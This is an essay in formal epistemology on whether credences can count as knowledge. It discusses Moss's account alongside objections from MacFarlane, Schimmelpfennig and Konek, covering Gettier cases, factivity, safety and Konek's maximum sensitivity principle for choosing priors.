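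The biologist doesn't have to fully believe that her sample is fair, either. Suppose she is 0.95 confident that it is, and would be 0.5 confident of long wings if it were not. Her credence that the next fly has long wings should then be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.785. She has allowed for a bad sample, but she is still lucky to have asked an honest assistant. She fully believes that 80 of the 100 specimens had long wings, but she knows this, so that belief can't be what is wrong.

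The conservative could insist that everyone in these cases has some hidden full belief that isn't knowledge, but she would need a reason beyond protecting her view. The cases of Alice and the biologist therefore support Moss better than Mary's case does.

### What the lucky credences lack

Konek sets out Moss's diagnosis as an argument. Being knowledge is a merit in an opinion, and luck prevents an opinion from being knowledge. Smith's belief and Mary's credence are both accurate mainly by luck, so both lack the merit of being knowledge.

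Someone who thinks that no credence is ever knowledge will agree that Mary's isn't, but will deny that it could have been knowledge if Mary had really seen Bob. The diagnosis tacitly assumes that it could have been, because if no credence is ever knowledge, failing to be knowledge can't explain what is wrong with Mary's in particular. The diagnosis is therefore an argument to the best explanation, and its main attraction is that it explains what is wrong with Smith's belief and Mary's credence in the same way.

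A rival explanation is that luck is simply a defect in any opinion. Konek thinks it would be better to identify a merit that both opinions lack. But his paper describes a merit that can be defined without mentioning knowledge, which is accuracy that comes from the believer's skill in using her evidence. He treats it as a requirement for probabilistic knowledge. Someone who doubts that there is such knowledge could adopt the requirement as a further standard for credences without accepting that credences can be knowledge.

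She would still have to give up the claim that coherence, justification and accuracy cover everything that makes one credence better than another. Mary's credences can be coherent, and her credence about Bob is justified and accurate, but something is still wrong with it. This seems to be the most secure result of the Gettier cases, and it holds whether or not we use the word "knowledge". MacFarlane has serious objections to Moss's view, but he agrees that there are Gettier cases for partial belief and that a distinction between knowledge and justification would be useful there.

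Moss has a weaker thesis for readers who are unwilling to call a 0.8 credence knowledge. They can reserve the word for full beliefs and still accept that a credence can have the same merit as knowledge, which would make it quasi-knowledge. The biologist's credence would presumably have had this merit if all her assistants had been honest. A rule to act only on what you know could be extended to quasi-knowledge.

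Anyone who adopts the weaker thesis can't cite ordinary speech as evidence for it, because people say that Ann knows it will probably rain, not that she quasi-knows it. They also have to explain why luck undermines knowledge and quasi-knowledge in the same way if the two are different.

We also can't settle the question by checking credences against a definition of knowledge. Greco notes that Moss follows Williamson in doubting that anyone can give one. According to Smartt, Moss considers many of the conditions that philosophers have proposed for knowledge, including reliability, sensitivity and skill, and argues that credences can meet each of them. If she is right, the best remaining reason not to call a credence knowledge is probably the worry about factivity, that a credence doesn't seem to be the kind of thing that can be true.

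## In what sense must a known probability be true?

If only truths can be known, it seems that a 0.5 credence that a coin landed heads cannot be knowledge, because the way the coin landed does not make the credence true or false.

Moss finds some evidence against this in ordinary speech. She adapts an example from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which spies in London eavesdrop on criminals in Paris. The criminals have misleading evidence about where James Bond is, and one of them says, "It is unlikely that Bond is in London." The spies are almost certain that he is in London and object, "That's false." They can say this even if they agree that the criminals' evidence suggests he is in Paris.

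The unpublished critical note *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* proposes instead that the spies are rejecting a mere suggestion that Bond is not in London. If the criminal had said that it was 0.1 likely that he was there, "No, it's not" would be an odd reply, because her forecast explicitly allowed for his being there. The spies could only call the forecast inaccurate or disagree with it. But people do contradict numerical forecasts. If someone says a fair coin is 0.1 likely to have landed heads, "No, it's 0.5 likely" is a good answer. We still need to explain what "true" and "false" mean when applied to such claims.

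### Two versions of factivity

Moss considers two ways to state factivity. On the first, if you know something at a possible world (a complete way things could be), it is true at that world. This suits propositions, which are true at some worlds and false at others. The content of a 0.5 credence is a set of probability measures, which doesn't obviously divide worlds this way, so the credence seems either to fail the test or to be ineligible for it.

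The second version is about which inferences are valid. From "Ann knows that it will rain", you can infer "It will rain", and the same goes for anything else you put after "knows that". Which version we choose hardly matters for full beliefs, but it matters a great deal for credences, because we can apply the second version by checking only whether one set of measures lies inside another, without considering whether a set is true at a world.

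The content of "Ann knows that it will probably rain" is a set of probability measures, as is the content of "It will probably rain". You can validly infer the second sentence from the first if every measure in the first one's set gives rain a probability above 0.5. If your own credence in rain is 0.7, you may believe that Ann knows, provided you also think that she formed her opinion in the right way. If your credence is 0.3, you can't believe that she knows, but you can still say that she has good grounds for her opinion.

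Moss tests this with the sentence "John knows that it is probably raining, and Bob knows that it probably isn't." It sounds contradictory, and the second version of factivity explains why. You need a credence in rain above 0.5 to believe the first half and below 0.5 to believe the second. If "probably" meant "probable on the knower's evidence", the sentence should sound as acceptable as "John has evidence for rain and Bob has evidence against it", since John may have heard dripping while Bob was looking at a dry window.

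Knowledge attributions therefore have probabilistic contents themselves, and MacFarlane says Moss is willing to accept this. When you say that Ann knows it will probably rain, you partly express your own credence in rain.

The knower doesn't have to think about probability, or about whether her credence is true. In the *Analysis* symposium on Moss's book, Dorothy Edgington worried that believing a probabilistic content takes more self-consciousness and more concepts than believing a proposition. Her example was Fido, a dog with no concept of probability. Moss (2020), in *Replies to Edgington, Pavese, and Campbell-Moore and Konek*, agrees that dogs have probabilistic beliefs. Fido sits near the children at dinner because he believes that they are likelier than the adults to drop food. Like the child who finds rain likelier than snow, he needs no concept of probability to believe this. Moss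 adds that you need no concept of a possible world to believe that Jones smokes. This seems right, and it fits the second version of factivity. If you say that Fido knows the children are likelier to drop food, you must find them likelier to drop it too, but Fido doesn't have to consider whether his belief is true.

Moss's account of truth is equally undemanding. It is true that it will probably rain if and only if it will probably rain, so calling Ann's opinion true means agreeing with it. Schimmelpfennig (2023), in *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, calls this a deflationary answer, because accepting that a claim is true is just accepting the claim. Easwaran describes it as a sort of expressivism, the view that such claims express a state of mind instead of describing a fact. He points out that we call it true that the Earth will probably warm by at least 1°C in the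 next century, and false that it will probably warm by at least 10°C, even though it will warm by some exact amount.

### The coin under the hand

A sceptic can accept the second version of factivity and still try to show that nobody knows a probability between 0 and 1. Take the fair coin that your friend has tossed and covered. MacFarlane sets out an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. The coin landed heads or it landed tails.
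2. If it landed heads, it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads.
3. If it landed tails, it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads.
4. So it is not 0.5 likely that it landed heads.

The second line seems right because a coin that landed heads certainly landed heads, and the third because a coin that landed tails certainly did not. If the fourth line follows, factivity implies that you don't know that heads is 0.5 likely. The same reasoning would apply to 0.2 or 0.9, so the only probabilities you could know would be 0 and 1.

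Moss replies that the fourth line doesn't follow. You are certain that the coin landed heads or tails without being certain of either, because your measure gives 0.5 to each and 1 to the disjunction. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that either it is certain that the coin landed heads or it is certain that it landed tails. This holds only for measures that give heads 0 or 1, and yours gives it 0.5.

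The two conditionals then pose no problem, because they describe what your credence should be once you take one result for granted, and you have not yet learned either one.

MacFarlane thinks this is the right approach, and compares the argument to a puzzle about trapped miners that he and Niko Kolodny had discussed. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, floodwater is on the way, and you have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If you block the right one, all ten survive. If you block the wrong one, all ten drown, and if you block neither, one drowns. If the miners are in A, you should block A, and if they are in B, you should block B. But you don't know where they are, so you should block neither. "Should" depends on your information here, as "likely" does in the coin argument, so you can't simply reason from each possibility and combine the results.

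*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* tries to revive the argument without the word "or". It argues that if the coin landed heads, it isn't 0.5 likely that it landed heads, and that the same is true if it landed tails. Since those are the only two cases, it concludes that it isn't 0.5 likely that the coin landed heads. The note admits that Moss can read the cases as "it is certain that it landed heads" and "it is certain that it landed tails", which are not exhaustive, but objects that this would make the conditionals trivial. That doesn't seem to be much of a problem. It was always fairly trivial that a coin certain to have landed heads is not 0.5 likely to have landed heads, and the argument was only interesting because it seemed to lead from there to a conclusion about a coin nobody had seen.

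### Lucy's ticket and your future self

Suppose Lucy has one ticket in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and a single winner. The draw has taken place, but neither of you has heard the result. It seems right to say that Lucy knows she has probably lost. Then you read in the newspaper that she won. You will no longer say that she knows she has probably lost, or even that she knew it earlier. Yet her ticket, evidence and credence haven't changed.

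Moss can explain why you changed your mind. At breakfast you thought the probability that Lucy had lost was 0.999, and now you think it is 0. Since you no longer think she has probably lost, you can't think she knows it. You can reasonably withdraw a claim when you learn more.

MacFarlane objects that you can often foresee the change. Suppose you know that the covered coin is 0.5 likely to have landed heads, and you are about to lift your hand. You will then be certain of heads or certain of tails, and it is hard to deny that you will know what you see. Either way, you will believe that heads is not 0.5 likely. But you now think that heads is 0.5 likely, and knowledge is factive, so you can't also say that your future self will know otherwise. You seem to have to expect that looking at the coin will make your future self "go off the rails", as MacFarlane puts it.

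Moss could reply that you are certain your future self will be right about which face is up, because he will believe it's heads if it's heads and tails if it's tails. This makes his situation look much less alarming, but it doesn't remove the problem. Whichever face he sees, he will believe that heads is not 0.5 likely, and you reject that now. You are in the odd position of calling a belief false while intending to adopt it once you have better evidence.

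MacFarlane proposes that a claim's truth is relative to whoever is assessing it. The claim that heads is 0.5 likely is true relative to your information before you lift the hand and false relative to your information afterwards. Judged by your present information, your future self will believe something false, but you can also see that the belief will be true relative to the information you will have then. MacFarlane thinks people should aim for beliefs that are true relative to their own information, so your future self will be believing as they should. He admits that the same worry arises for his own theory, but thinks relative truth provides a way to answer it.

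Moss rejects this option. She grants that a criminal with misleading evidence about where Bond is may be justified in her opinion. But she says that if the opinion is inconsistent with his actual location, it is not true for the criminal, "or indeed true in any sense".

MacFarlane doubts that Moss can even call your future self justified. He takes justified beliefs to be ones formed in a way that could be expected to lead to truth. Your future self will base his beliefs about probability on his own information, but from your present perspective, their truth depends on the information you have now, so he would seem to get them right only by accident. This point is less convincing than the original objection because it depends on a particular view of justification. If a credence is justified when it fits the believer's evidence, you can see that your future self will be justified, since he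 will have seen the coin.

### Arguments from ignorance

Schimmelpfennig thinks that, on Moss's account, much less than a newspaper could destroy knowledge like Lucy's. Her example is Thilo, who also has one ticket in a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. If he knows that he has probably lost, he should be able to know that it is not the case that he has certainly won, since "probably lost" and "certainly won" are inconsistent. But he can't know this, because he has only the odds to go on. So he does not know that he has probably lost. Schimmelpfennig calls this a probabilistic argument from ignorance, and notes that a sceptic could make one against any credence that rests only on statistics.

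According to Schimmelpfennig, Moss accepts both premises and answers that "know" depends on context. To know something, you need evidence that eliminates the relevant alternatives, and the sceptic makes an alternative relevant by bringing it up. Philosophers have given the same answer to someone who asks how you know you are not a brain in a vat. In most conversations nobody raises the question, so you know that you have hands. Similarly, Thilo would know that he had probably lost as long as nobody asked whether he had certainly won.

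Schimmelpfennig doubts that the comparison works, because hardly anyone thinks about being a brain in a vat when buying groceries, but people who hold lottery tickets do think about winning. If paying attention to a possibility makes it relevant, as Moss accepts, then Thilo will usually lack probabilistic knowledge and will soon lose any he gains. Schimmelpfennig therefore concludes that Moss's account makes such knowledge "a rare and unstable phenomenon, at best".

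She also imagines that Thilo isn't thinking about winning and goes from believing he has probably lost to fully believing he has lost. He surely doesn't know he has lost, so the possibility that he won must be relevant even though he is ignoring it. But then why wasn't it relevant a moment earlier, when he only believed he had probably lost?

Moss suggests two answers. The first is that anyone who thinks he has probably lost already has the possibility of winning in mind, so it does little to challenge his belief. The second is that raising this possibility against a belief about what is probable is a merely abstract move. Schimmelpfennig seems right to reply that having a possibility in mind should make it more relevant, not less, and that the second answer assumes the difference Moss needs to explain.

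But Moss may not need context here. "It is not certain that Thilo won" differs from "It is certain that Thilo did not win." A measure fits the first if it gives his winning anything less than 1, but it fits the second only if it gives his winning 0. Thilo cannot know from the odds that he did not win, but they seem enough for him to know that it isn't certain that he won. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* points out that Moss could have used this kind of answer and finds it curious that she didn't. Its guess at the reason is that Thilo would also agree that he might be the certain winner, which sounds odd next to a claim to know that he isn't. On Moss's own theory, though, "might" can apply to the possible results one at a time, while the "not" in the first premise does not. The argument seems to confuse the two, as the coin argument did.

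### Truth and the chance before the draw

Schimmelpfennig argues instead that Moss needs a more substantial account of truth, and proposes judging probability claims against a reference measure that depends on the assessor's total evidence. A claim is true for an assessor if the reference measure is in the claim's content. If all you know about Thilo's lottery is how it works, your reference measure assigns probability 0.999 to his losing. For you, "Thilo has probably lost" is then true and "Thilo has certainly won" is false, and Thilo has the evidence to see both. If you have read that he won, your reference measure assigns probability 0 to his losing, and his belief that he has probably lost is false for you.

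Schimmelpfennig uses a Gettier case to reject the obvious candidate for the reference measure, which is the one that gives evidential probabilities on the assessor's evidence. A citizen gets a letter saying that her town has drawn a ball for her from an urn with 999 losing balls and one winning ball. She concludes that she has probably lost. The letter is a trick by officials who planned a pleasant surprise, with 999 winning balls and one losing ball. But angry secretaries secretly reversed the numbers for a few draws, including hers, so her belief is right by luck. Schimmelpfennig wants to say that the letter could easily have misled her. But if a belief is true for the citizen whenever it matches her evidence, following the letter could never have led her wrong from her own point of view.

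So Schimmelpfennig uses chances instead. Her rule picks the chance at the earliest time for which the assessor's evidence is "admissible" in Lewis's sense, meaning that it bears on the result only through the chances at that time. Knowing how Thilo's lottery works is admissible just before the draw, when his chance of losing was 0.999, but a newspaper report of the result is admissible only after the draw, when his chance of losing was 0 or 1. If the officials' plan had gone ahead, the citizen's chance of losing would have been only 0.001, so her letter would have misled her.

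This works well for lotteries, but Schimmelpfennig accepts that it makes some moderate credences impossible to be true, because no moderate chance corresponds to them. If the chance that Jones smokes is 1, you might know that she probably smokes, or that she is at least 0.6 likely to smoke, but not that she is exactly 0.6 likely to.

The problem seems to extend further. Suppose you glimpse the covered coin between your friend's fingers and become 0.7 confident of heads. The glimpse tells you something about the result, not just about the chance before the toss, so your evidence is admissible only after the coin has landed. By then the chance of heads is 0 or 1, and your 0.7 is false either way. The same would be true of the woman who sees the cloth by candlelight and becomes 0.7 confident that it is green. Both credences are reasonable and come from ordinary perception, so if any moderate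 credences are knowledge, it would be strange if these were not.

### After the result is in

Moss's account has its own difficulty with exact numbers. Suppose the newspaper had reported that Lucy lost. You could still say that she knew she had probably lost, because you would now give her losing a probability of 1, which is more than 0.5. But you could not say that she knew her loss was 0.999 likely, because 1 is not 0.999. If the newspaper had reported that she won, you would deny that she knew either. So anyone who claims to know that something is exactly 0.999 likely should expect everyone who learns the outcome, whatever it is, to deny that they knew this.

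We don't usually treat good judges of probability that way. After your friend lifts the hand, it seems fine to say that you knew heads was 0.5 likely. Moss can reply that such remarks are about the chance before the toss, or about the evidence you had then. Similarly, Schimmelpfennig takes "for all Thilo knows, he has probably lost" to express a proposition about Thilo's evidence. But if saying after the event that someone knew an exact probability only credits them with a full belief about chances or evidence, Moss's opponents will ask why saying it before the event should be understood differently.

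Relative truth would help Moss here, and Schimmelpfennig reports that Moss calls her theory "relativist friendly". Moss could say that your 0.5 credence is false relative to what everyone knows now but was true relative to what you knew then, and that we are giving you credit for its having been true in that sense. The coin argument would still fail for the reason she gives. But a credence that is true relative to your own information is little more than a credence that fits your evidence, and someone who denies that credences can be knowledge can already call such a credence justified.

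## When is a good credence more than luck?

The biologist is 0.8 confident that the next fly will have long wings, but her credence is right only because she happened to ask an honest assistant for specimens. Philosophers often use safety or sensitivity to explain what someone in her position lacks.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives Timothy Williamson's version of safety: if you know something, you "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". Under Robert Nozick's version of sensitivity, you know something only if you would not have believed it by the same method had it been false. In an example from Bertrand Russell, a man's belief fails both conditions. At noon, he sees a clock that reads noon and believes it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. His belief is unsafe, because he would have been wrong if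 he had looked five minutes later. It is also insensitive, because even if it had not been noon, the clock would have read noon and he would have believed it.

On Williamson's version, a belief is safe only if the believer avoids error in every world similar enough to the actual one. He doubts that anyone can say which worlds are similar enough without relying on judgments about who knows what, so he does not offer safety as an independent test for knowledge. In *Probability and Danger* (2009), he also denies that safety is a matter of probability, arguing that people can know some objectively improbable things, such as a very long conjunction of ordinary truths that each have a small chance of being false. Lotteries seem to show that a highly probable belief can also be unsafe. Lucy's ticket was 0.999 likely to lose, but it could easily have won, because the draw only had to go slightly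 differently.

Moss (2013), in *Epistemology Formalized*, claims that probabilistic knowledge is also safe and sensitive. Her versions of these conditions use a sentence where the usual ones use the name of a proposition, much like the second version of factivity. If you know that it is raining, you could not easily have believed that it was raining when it was not. Similarly, if the biologist knows that the next fly is 0.8 likely to have long wings, she could not easily have believed this when the fly was not 0.8 likely to have them. And if her belief is sensitive, she would not have believed this had the fly not been 0.8 likely to have long wings.

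Suppose a disgruntled assistant could easily have brought her 30 flies with long wings and 70 with short ones. She would then have been 0.3 confident that the next fly would have long wings, but the colony would have been the same, so the probability would still have been 0.8. Because she could easily have been wrong in this way, her actual credence is not knowledge.

On a very strict reading, this case is irrelevant, because in it she no longer believes that long wings are 0.8 likely. But that reading also causes a problem for full beliefs. Someone who guesses that 17 times 13 is 221 could not have believed that falsely, because it is necessarily true, yet her guess is not knowledge. Duncan Pritchard, another defender of safety, therefore requires that the believer could not easily have formed a different, false belief by the same method. The biologist does not meet this wider condition.

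Konek suggests another version, on which a credence is knowledge only if it could not easily have been wildly inaccurate. He notes that this version needs a threshold for "wildly", while Moss's does not. It also seems too strict. Lucy could easily have won the lottery, and her 0.999 credence that she lost would then have been off by 0.999. If someone can know that a lottery ticket has probably lost, the test should not be how far the credence could easily have been from the outcome.

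### What is likely at another world?

Moss's versions still depend on what would have been 0.8 likely in other circumstances, and MacFarlane doubts that this makes sense. Safety concerns what is true at nearby worlds, but a probabilistic content distinguishes between states of information, not worlds.

Moss answers, in a passage of her book that MacFarlane quotes, that a probabilistic content can be true at a world. The content that Jones is 0.6 likely to smoke is true at a world if and only if that world is 0.6 likely to be one where Jones smokes. This condition is itself a probabilistic content, which you believe when you are 0.6 confident that Jones smokes at that world.

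You can be unsure what happens at a particular possible world, because we usually pick out worlds with short descriptions, such as "the world most like this one, except that I left home ten minutes later this morning". That description doesn't settle whether Jones smokes there, so you can be 0.6 confident that he does.

MacFarlane thinks Moss could probably extend the account to mixed contents, although she gives no general method. "Either the president will be Trump or it will probably be Clinton" would be true at a world if either Trump becomes president there or it is probably a world where Clinton does. He is less sure about the partitions, because the original sentence might depend on the question of which party will win, but the new one would have to depend on the different question of which party wins at that world.

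A sceptic can turn this account against Moss. You are 0.5 confident that the covered coin landed heads, and there is surely a close world where it landed tails. Your belief is true at that world only if the world is 0.5 likely to be one where the coin landed heads. But we picked it out as a world where the coin landed tails, so that probability is 0. Your belief is therefore false at a close world, which makes it unsafe. The same argument works if we pick out a close world as one where the coin landed heads.

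Moss replies that how likely something is depends on how you think of it. Suppose ticket 23,433 won last night's lottery, and people on television nicknamed the winning ticket "Winner". If you do not know which ticket won, you should think it very unlikely that ticket 23,433 did, but not at all unlikely that Winner did, even though they are the same ticket.

Moss says the same about worlds. If you think of a world as the one most like ours except that the coin landed tails, heads is not 0.5 likely there. But heads is 0.5 likely if you think of it as the one most like ours except that your friend flipped the coin a bit harder, even if it is the same world. Claims about every member of a group can also depend on how you describe the members. "Every ticket probably lost" seems true if you think of the tickets by number, but false if you think of them as the winning ticket and the losing ones.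 Safety is a claim about every close world, so on her account, whether your 0.5 credence is knowledge depends on how we think about those worlds.

MacFarlane objects that this concedes too much. He imagines a man with a lottery ticket who says that he probably lost. A sceptic tells him that he does not know this, because his ticket could easily have been the winner, and then it would not have been true that he probably lost. Moss seems forced to admit that the sceptic has described the close worlds in a way that makes the man's belief unsafe. But the man could naturally reply that he bought the ticket because he imagined winning so vividly, and that he knew, and still knows, that it probably isn't the winner.

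Moss could try to exclude descriptions that give away the outcome. The biologist goes wrong at the world where another assistant collected the flies, and this description does not mention the next fly's wings. Your credence in heads goes wrong only at worlds that we describe by how the coin landed. Under this restriction, your credence could be knowledge while the biologist's could not, which seems right.

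However, this rule would have to apply only to probabilities. The driver who sees a real barn among façades has an unsafe belief because she could easily have been looking at a façade, and that description specifies whether she is looking at a barn. Moss would need to explain why we can describe worlds by the outcome when we assess a full belief but not when we assess a credence.

MacFarlane thinks she would do better to say that safety does not apply to contents that sort information states, and to look for another condition that excludes luck. His own contents pair worlds with information states, so he can change the world while keeping the information fixed. If "Heads is 0.5 likely" is true at this world, it is then true at every world, and the belief is trivially safe. This does not worry him, because true mathematical beliefs are also trivially safe, and safety was only meant to be necessary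 for knowledge. But if safety is trivial for credences, it cannot explain what is wrong with the biologist's credence.

### Accuracy that comes from skill

Konek takes from Pritchard the idea that knowledge requires cognitive ability as well as safety. He holds that a credence is knowledge only if its accuracy results from the believer's skill. Skill usually makes a credence safe, but not always. Suppose a skilled election forecaster is highly confident that candidate A will win, and A does win. She does not know that a gang planned to drug many of A's supporters that morning and failed only because they slipped on the ice and broke their vials. Her credence is accurate because of her skill, but it is unsafe because the plan could easily have succeeded.

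A second forecaster doesn't know how to interpret polls. A secret benefactor wants to build her confidence, so he finds out what she is predicting and pays voters to make it come true. Her credence is accurate and safe, but not because of any skill on her part.

The biologist resembles the first forecaster, since she reasons well from evidence that could easily have been misleading. Konek's ability condition therefore does not replace safety, and he does not claim that it does. He concentrates on ability because no method of choosing credences can protect you from interference like the goons' drugs, but a good method can keep your accuracy from depending on a lucky initial hunch.

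His example is two doctors, Jim and Betsy, who see a man with chest pain. They have the same evidence, which does not favour any explanation. Jim has a hunch that the man is hyperventilating, while Betsy spreads her credence more evenly. After some tests, both are confident that he is hyperventilating, and they are right. Jim's credences are slightly more accurate, but the tests barely changed them, so his accuracy owes more to his hunch and less to the tests than Betsy's does.

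On Konek's definition, you reason skilfully when the character of your evidence explains, to the greatest degree possible, how accurate your credences are. This is different from a tendency to be accurate, because a skilled person with poor evidence may not be accurate. A doctor who can only talk to her patient through a locked door may have to spread her credence over many illnesses. Her credences will be inaccurate, but any other skilled doctor in her position would have similar ones.

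Konek offers a way to tell whether a hunch explains someone's accuracy. He argues that an earlier fact helps to explain a later event only if it helps to explain why the event had the chance it did. An asthma drug that made no difference to your chance of recovering does not explain why you recovered. Similarly, if your chance of having accurate credences would have been the same whether your hunch was right or wrong, the hunch does not explain your accuracy. He compares this to a Mars rover that descends blind until it ejects its heat shield. If the rover is good at landing, its chance of touching down near the target hardly depends on where it happens to be when the shield comes off.

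This gives him a statistic you can calculate before an experiment. For each hypothesis, you work out how inaccurate your credences would be on average after the experiment if that hypothesis were true. The statistic is the largest of these averages minus the smallest. If it is small, your success hardly depends on whether your initial credences happened to favour the true hypothesis.

### Sixteen tosses of a coin

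Suppose you toss a coin 16 times to learn about its bias, which is its chance of landing heads. Your prior is your set of credences about the bias before the tosses, and your posterior is the set you have afterwards. We can take your estimate of the bias to be the posterior mean, the average of the possible biases weighted by your posterior credences. Your error is the squared distance between this estimate and the true bias.

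A uniform prior favours no bias over any other. If you start with it and see *k* heads, your estimate will be (*k* + 1)/18, as if you had seen one extra head and one extra tail. A prior called Beta(2, 2) favours biases near 0.5 and gives an estimate of (*k* + 2)/20, as if you had seen two extra of each. Someone with a strong hunch that the bias is about 5/7 might have a Beta(10, 4) prior, which gives an estimate of (*k* + 10)/30. The table shows the average error for each prior at three possible biases.

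| Prior | Bias 0 | Bias 0.5 | Bias 5/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Beta(10, 4) | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

With a bias of 0, every toss lands tails, so the uniform prior gives an estimate of 1/18 and an error of 1/324, or about 0.003. With a bias of 0.5, the number of heads varies between sets of tosses, and the average error is four times as large, at 4/324, or about 0.012. The error depends much more on the bias for someone with the hunch, whose average error is 0.004 if the hunch is right but 0.111 if the bias is 0.

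With the Beta(2, 2) prior, the average error is 0.01 whatever the bias is. For a bias of *b*, it is

[16*b*(1 − *b*) + 4(1 − 2*b*)²] / 400.

The first term arises because the number of heads varies, and the second because the prior moves your estimate towards 0.5. As *b* approaches 0.5, the first term grows by as much as the second shrinks, so the two always add up to 4.

Konek's own test scores all of your posterior credences about the bias, not just their mean, using a rule that extends squared distance to credences over a continuous range. He finds that the Beta prior with the smallest statistic is Beta(1.45, 1.45) for 8 tosses and roughly Beta(2, 2) for 20. For 5 tosses, he also tries squared error on the posterior mean, and finds that about Beta(1.2, 1.2) scores best on both measures. He leaves open whether the two measures agree in general.

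The two measures do not seem to agree exactly. For squared error, the average error is the same at every bias when both numbers in the Beta prior are half the square root of the number of tosses, which is about 1.4 for 8 tosses and 2.2 for 20. For 16 tosses, Beta(2, 2) is therefore exactly right for squared error, but presumably only close to the best prior on Konek's main measure.

### Equal credence or an equal chance of discovery?

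Konek uses his statistic to choose priors. Under his maximum sensitivity principle, you choose the prior with the smallest statistic among those that are coherent, follow Lewis's principle about chance and fit any evidence you already have. With the better-known maximum entropy principle, you would instead choose the prior that is as close to uniform as your evidence allows, which is the uniform prior itself if you have no evidence about the coin.

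Konek agrees that maximum entropy does much better than a strong hunch. But he thinks skilled reasoning gives each hypothesis an equal chance of being discovered if it is true, which does not always mean giving each one equal credence. If a coin's bias is close to 1, you will probably see almost nothing but heads, which would persuade nearly anyone. Biases near 0.5 tend to produce less striking results, so they need more credence at the start. Konek compares this to a teacher who has to listen more carefully to the quiet children to give everyone's opinion equal consideration.

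One objection is that equal chances of success are too easy to get. A rover with no parachute has the same chance of landing well wherever it starts, which is zero. Konek replies that his principle considers only coherent priors that follow Lewis's principle, and he proves that no other prior can be expected to do better than one of these on every hypothesis.

Still, lowering the statistic can reduce accuracy somewhat. In the 16-toss example, the average error over all possible biases, weighted equally, is about 0.0093 for the uniform prior and 0.01 for Beta(2, 2). Konek could answer that equal weighting already assumes the uniform prior. He makes a similar point about other measures of how much accuracy varies, since it is hard to justify any weighting of the hypotheses without favouring some prior.

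Maximum entropy also yields different credences depending on how you describe the problem. If you start with uniform credences about the bias and see two heads, your estimate of the bias will be 0.75. If you start with uniform credences about the square root of the bias, it will be 0.71. Konek admits that his principle also depends on the description, but he thinks it gives us a reason to prefer one. You want to know how likely the next toss is to land heads, and if you follow Lewis's principle, your credence in heads will equal your estimate of the bias, not of its square root.

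More strangely, your prior should depend on how many tosses you plan to make. Konek defends this by saying that a prior is partly a strategy for handling data you don't have yet. Similarly, the best way for a rover to use its first 500 pounds of fuel may depend on how much it has in total.

But suppose you plan 8 tosses and your friend plans 20, and you both have to stop after seeing the same five heads. With the priors he recommends, you will be about 0.82 confident of heads on the next toss, and your friend about 0.78. You may both know that heads is more than 0.7 likely, but factivity implies that you cannot both know your exact numbers. It is hard to see how your plans could determine which of you does.

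The ability condition also looks too strict if your evidence has to explain your accuracy "to the greatest degree possible". Anyone who started with a uniform prior would then fail to get probabilistic knowledge from 16 tosses, even though Konek calls the credences that maximum entropy recommends reasonably good candidates for it. He notes that Pritchard's condition is slightly weaker and requires only that your success be creditable to your ability to a significant degree. This weaker condition seems more plausible for credences too.

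The maximum sensitivity principle works best for a fixed number of independent, identical trials with a known, finite list of possible outcomes. Konek's examples include testing rocket prototypes to see which parts fail and testing a drug whose possible side effects are known. He admits that it is unclear how to apply the principle when you don't know the possible outcomes, or in fields such as palaeontology and geology, where new data do not usually come from repeated trials. He also leaves open whether imprecise credences would sometimes do better.

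The ability condition can still apply where the principle provides no guidance on priors. Mary's high credence that Bob is asleep does not come from an experiment with repeated trials, but we can still tell that her evidence does not explain why that credence is accurate, because the man she saw was Bob's brother.

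## Is knowledge of a probability just knowledge of chances or evidence?

When people know that something is probable, perhaps they know an ordinary proposition about a chance, or about how strongly some evidence supports an outcome. This account may be simpler, because we could keep the usual conditions on knowledge and would not have to explain how a credence can be true.

### Knowing the chance

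On the simplest account of this kind, you know that rain is 0.2 likely if and only if you know that the chance of rain is 0.2. This works well for dice, lotteries and radioactive atoms. It also fits the rule that Lewis called the Principal Principle, which says how a known chance should affect your confidence. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, give a basic form of it:

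E(*p* | O(*p*) = *n*) = *n*

Here O is the chance and E is the evidential probability. Given that the chance of *p* is *n*, the evidence supports *p* to degree *n*. Lewis restricted the principle to people whose evidence bears on *p* only by bearing on the chance of *p*.

Suppose a nurse knows that a drug has a 0.2 chance of making her next patient drowsy, and she has no other evidence about how he will react. Under the principle, she should be 0.2 confident that he will become drowsy. If she has that credence because she knows the chance, the credence seems to be knowledge. So Moss can agree that knowing a chance is one way to get probabilistic knowledge.

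But the nurse can reach the same credence without knowing that the chance is 0.2. Suppose the chance of drowsiness is 0.1 with the old batch of the drug and 0.5 with the new one, and she is 0.75 confident that her bottle is from the old batch. Her credence in drowsiness should be 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.2. Yet she knows that the chance is not 0.2, since it is either 0.1 or 0.5. A defender of the chance account could say that she knows the average of the possible chances. But that average is weighted by her 0.75 credence about the batch, which is not a belief about chance, because the bottle in her hand already comes from one batch or the other.

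Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, takes the usual counterexample from Konek. Amy is 0.5 confident that the carrier brought her package this morning. The morning is over, so the chance that he brought it is already 0 or 1, and Amy knows this. If her credence were a belief that the chance is now 0.5, she would believe something she knows to be false.

The account could instead use an earlier chance, as Schimmelpfennig does in her theory of truth. But the chance at dawn might have been 0.95 if the package was in the van and 0.02 if it was still in another city, and Amy might have no idea where it was. Other credences have never had a matching chance. Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, imagine Fred, who is 0.5 confident of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A mathematical claim is necessarily true or necessarily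 false, so its chance was never 0.5.

Frequencies do not help much either. Moon and Jackson agree with David Christensen that someone who is 0.4 confident that Jocko cheated on Friday's test need not be thinking about how many people in some group cheated.

### Matching the evidence

An event's evidential probability can stay at 0.5 after its chance has changed. In an example from Buchanan and Dogramaci, you toss a fair coin to decide whether to toss a double-headed or a double-tailed coin next. If you don't see how the first coin lands, the evidential probability of heads on the second toss is 0.5, although its chance is now 0 or 1.

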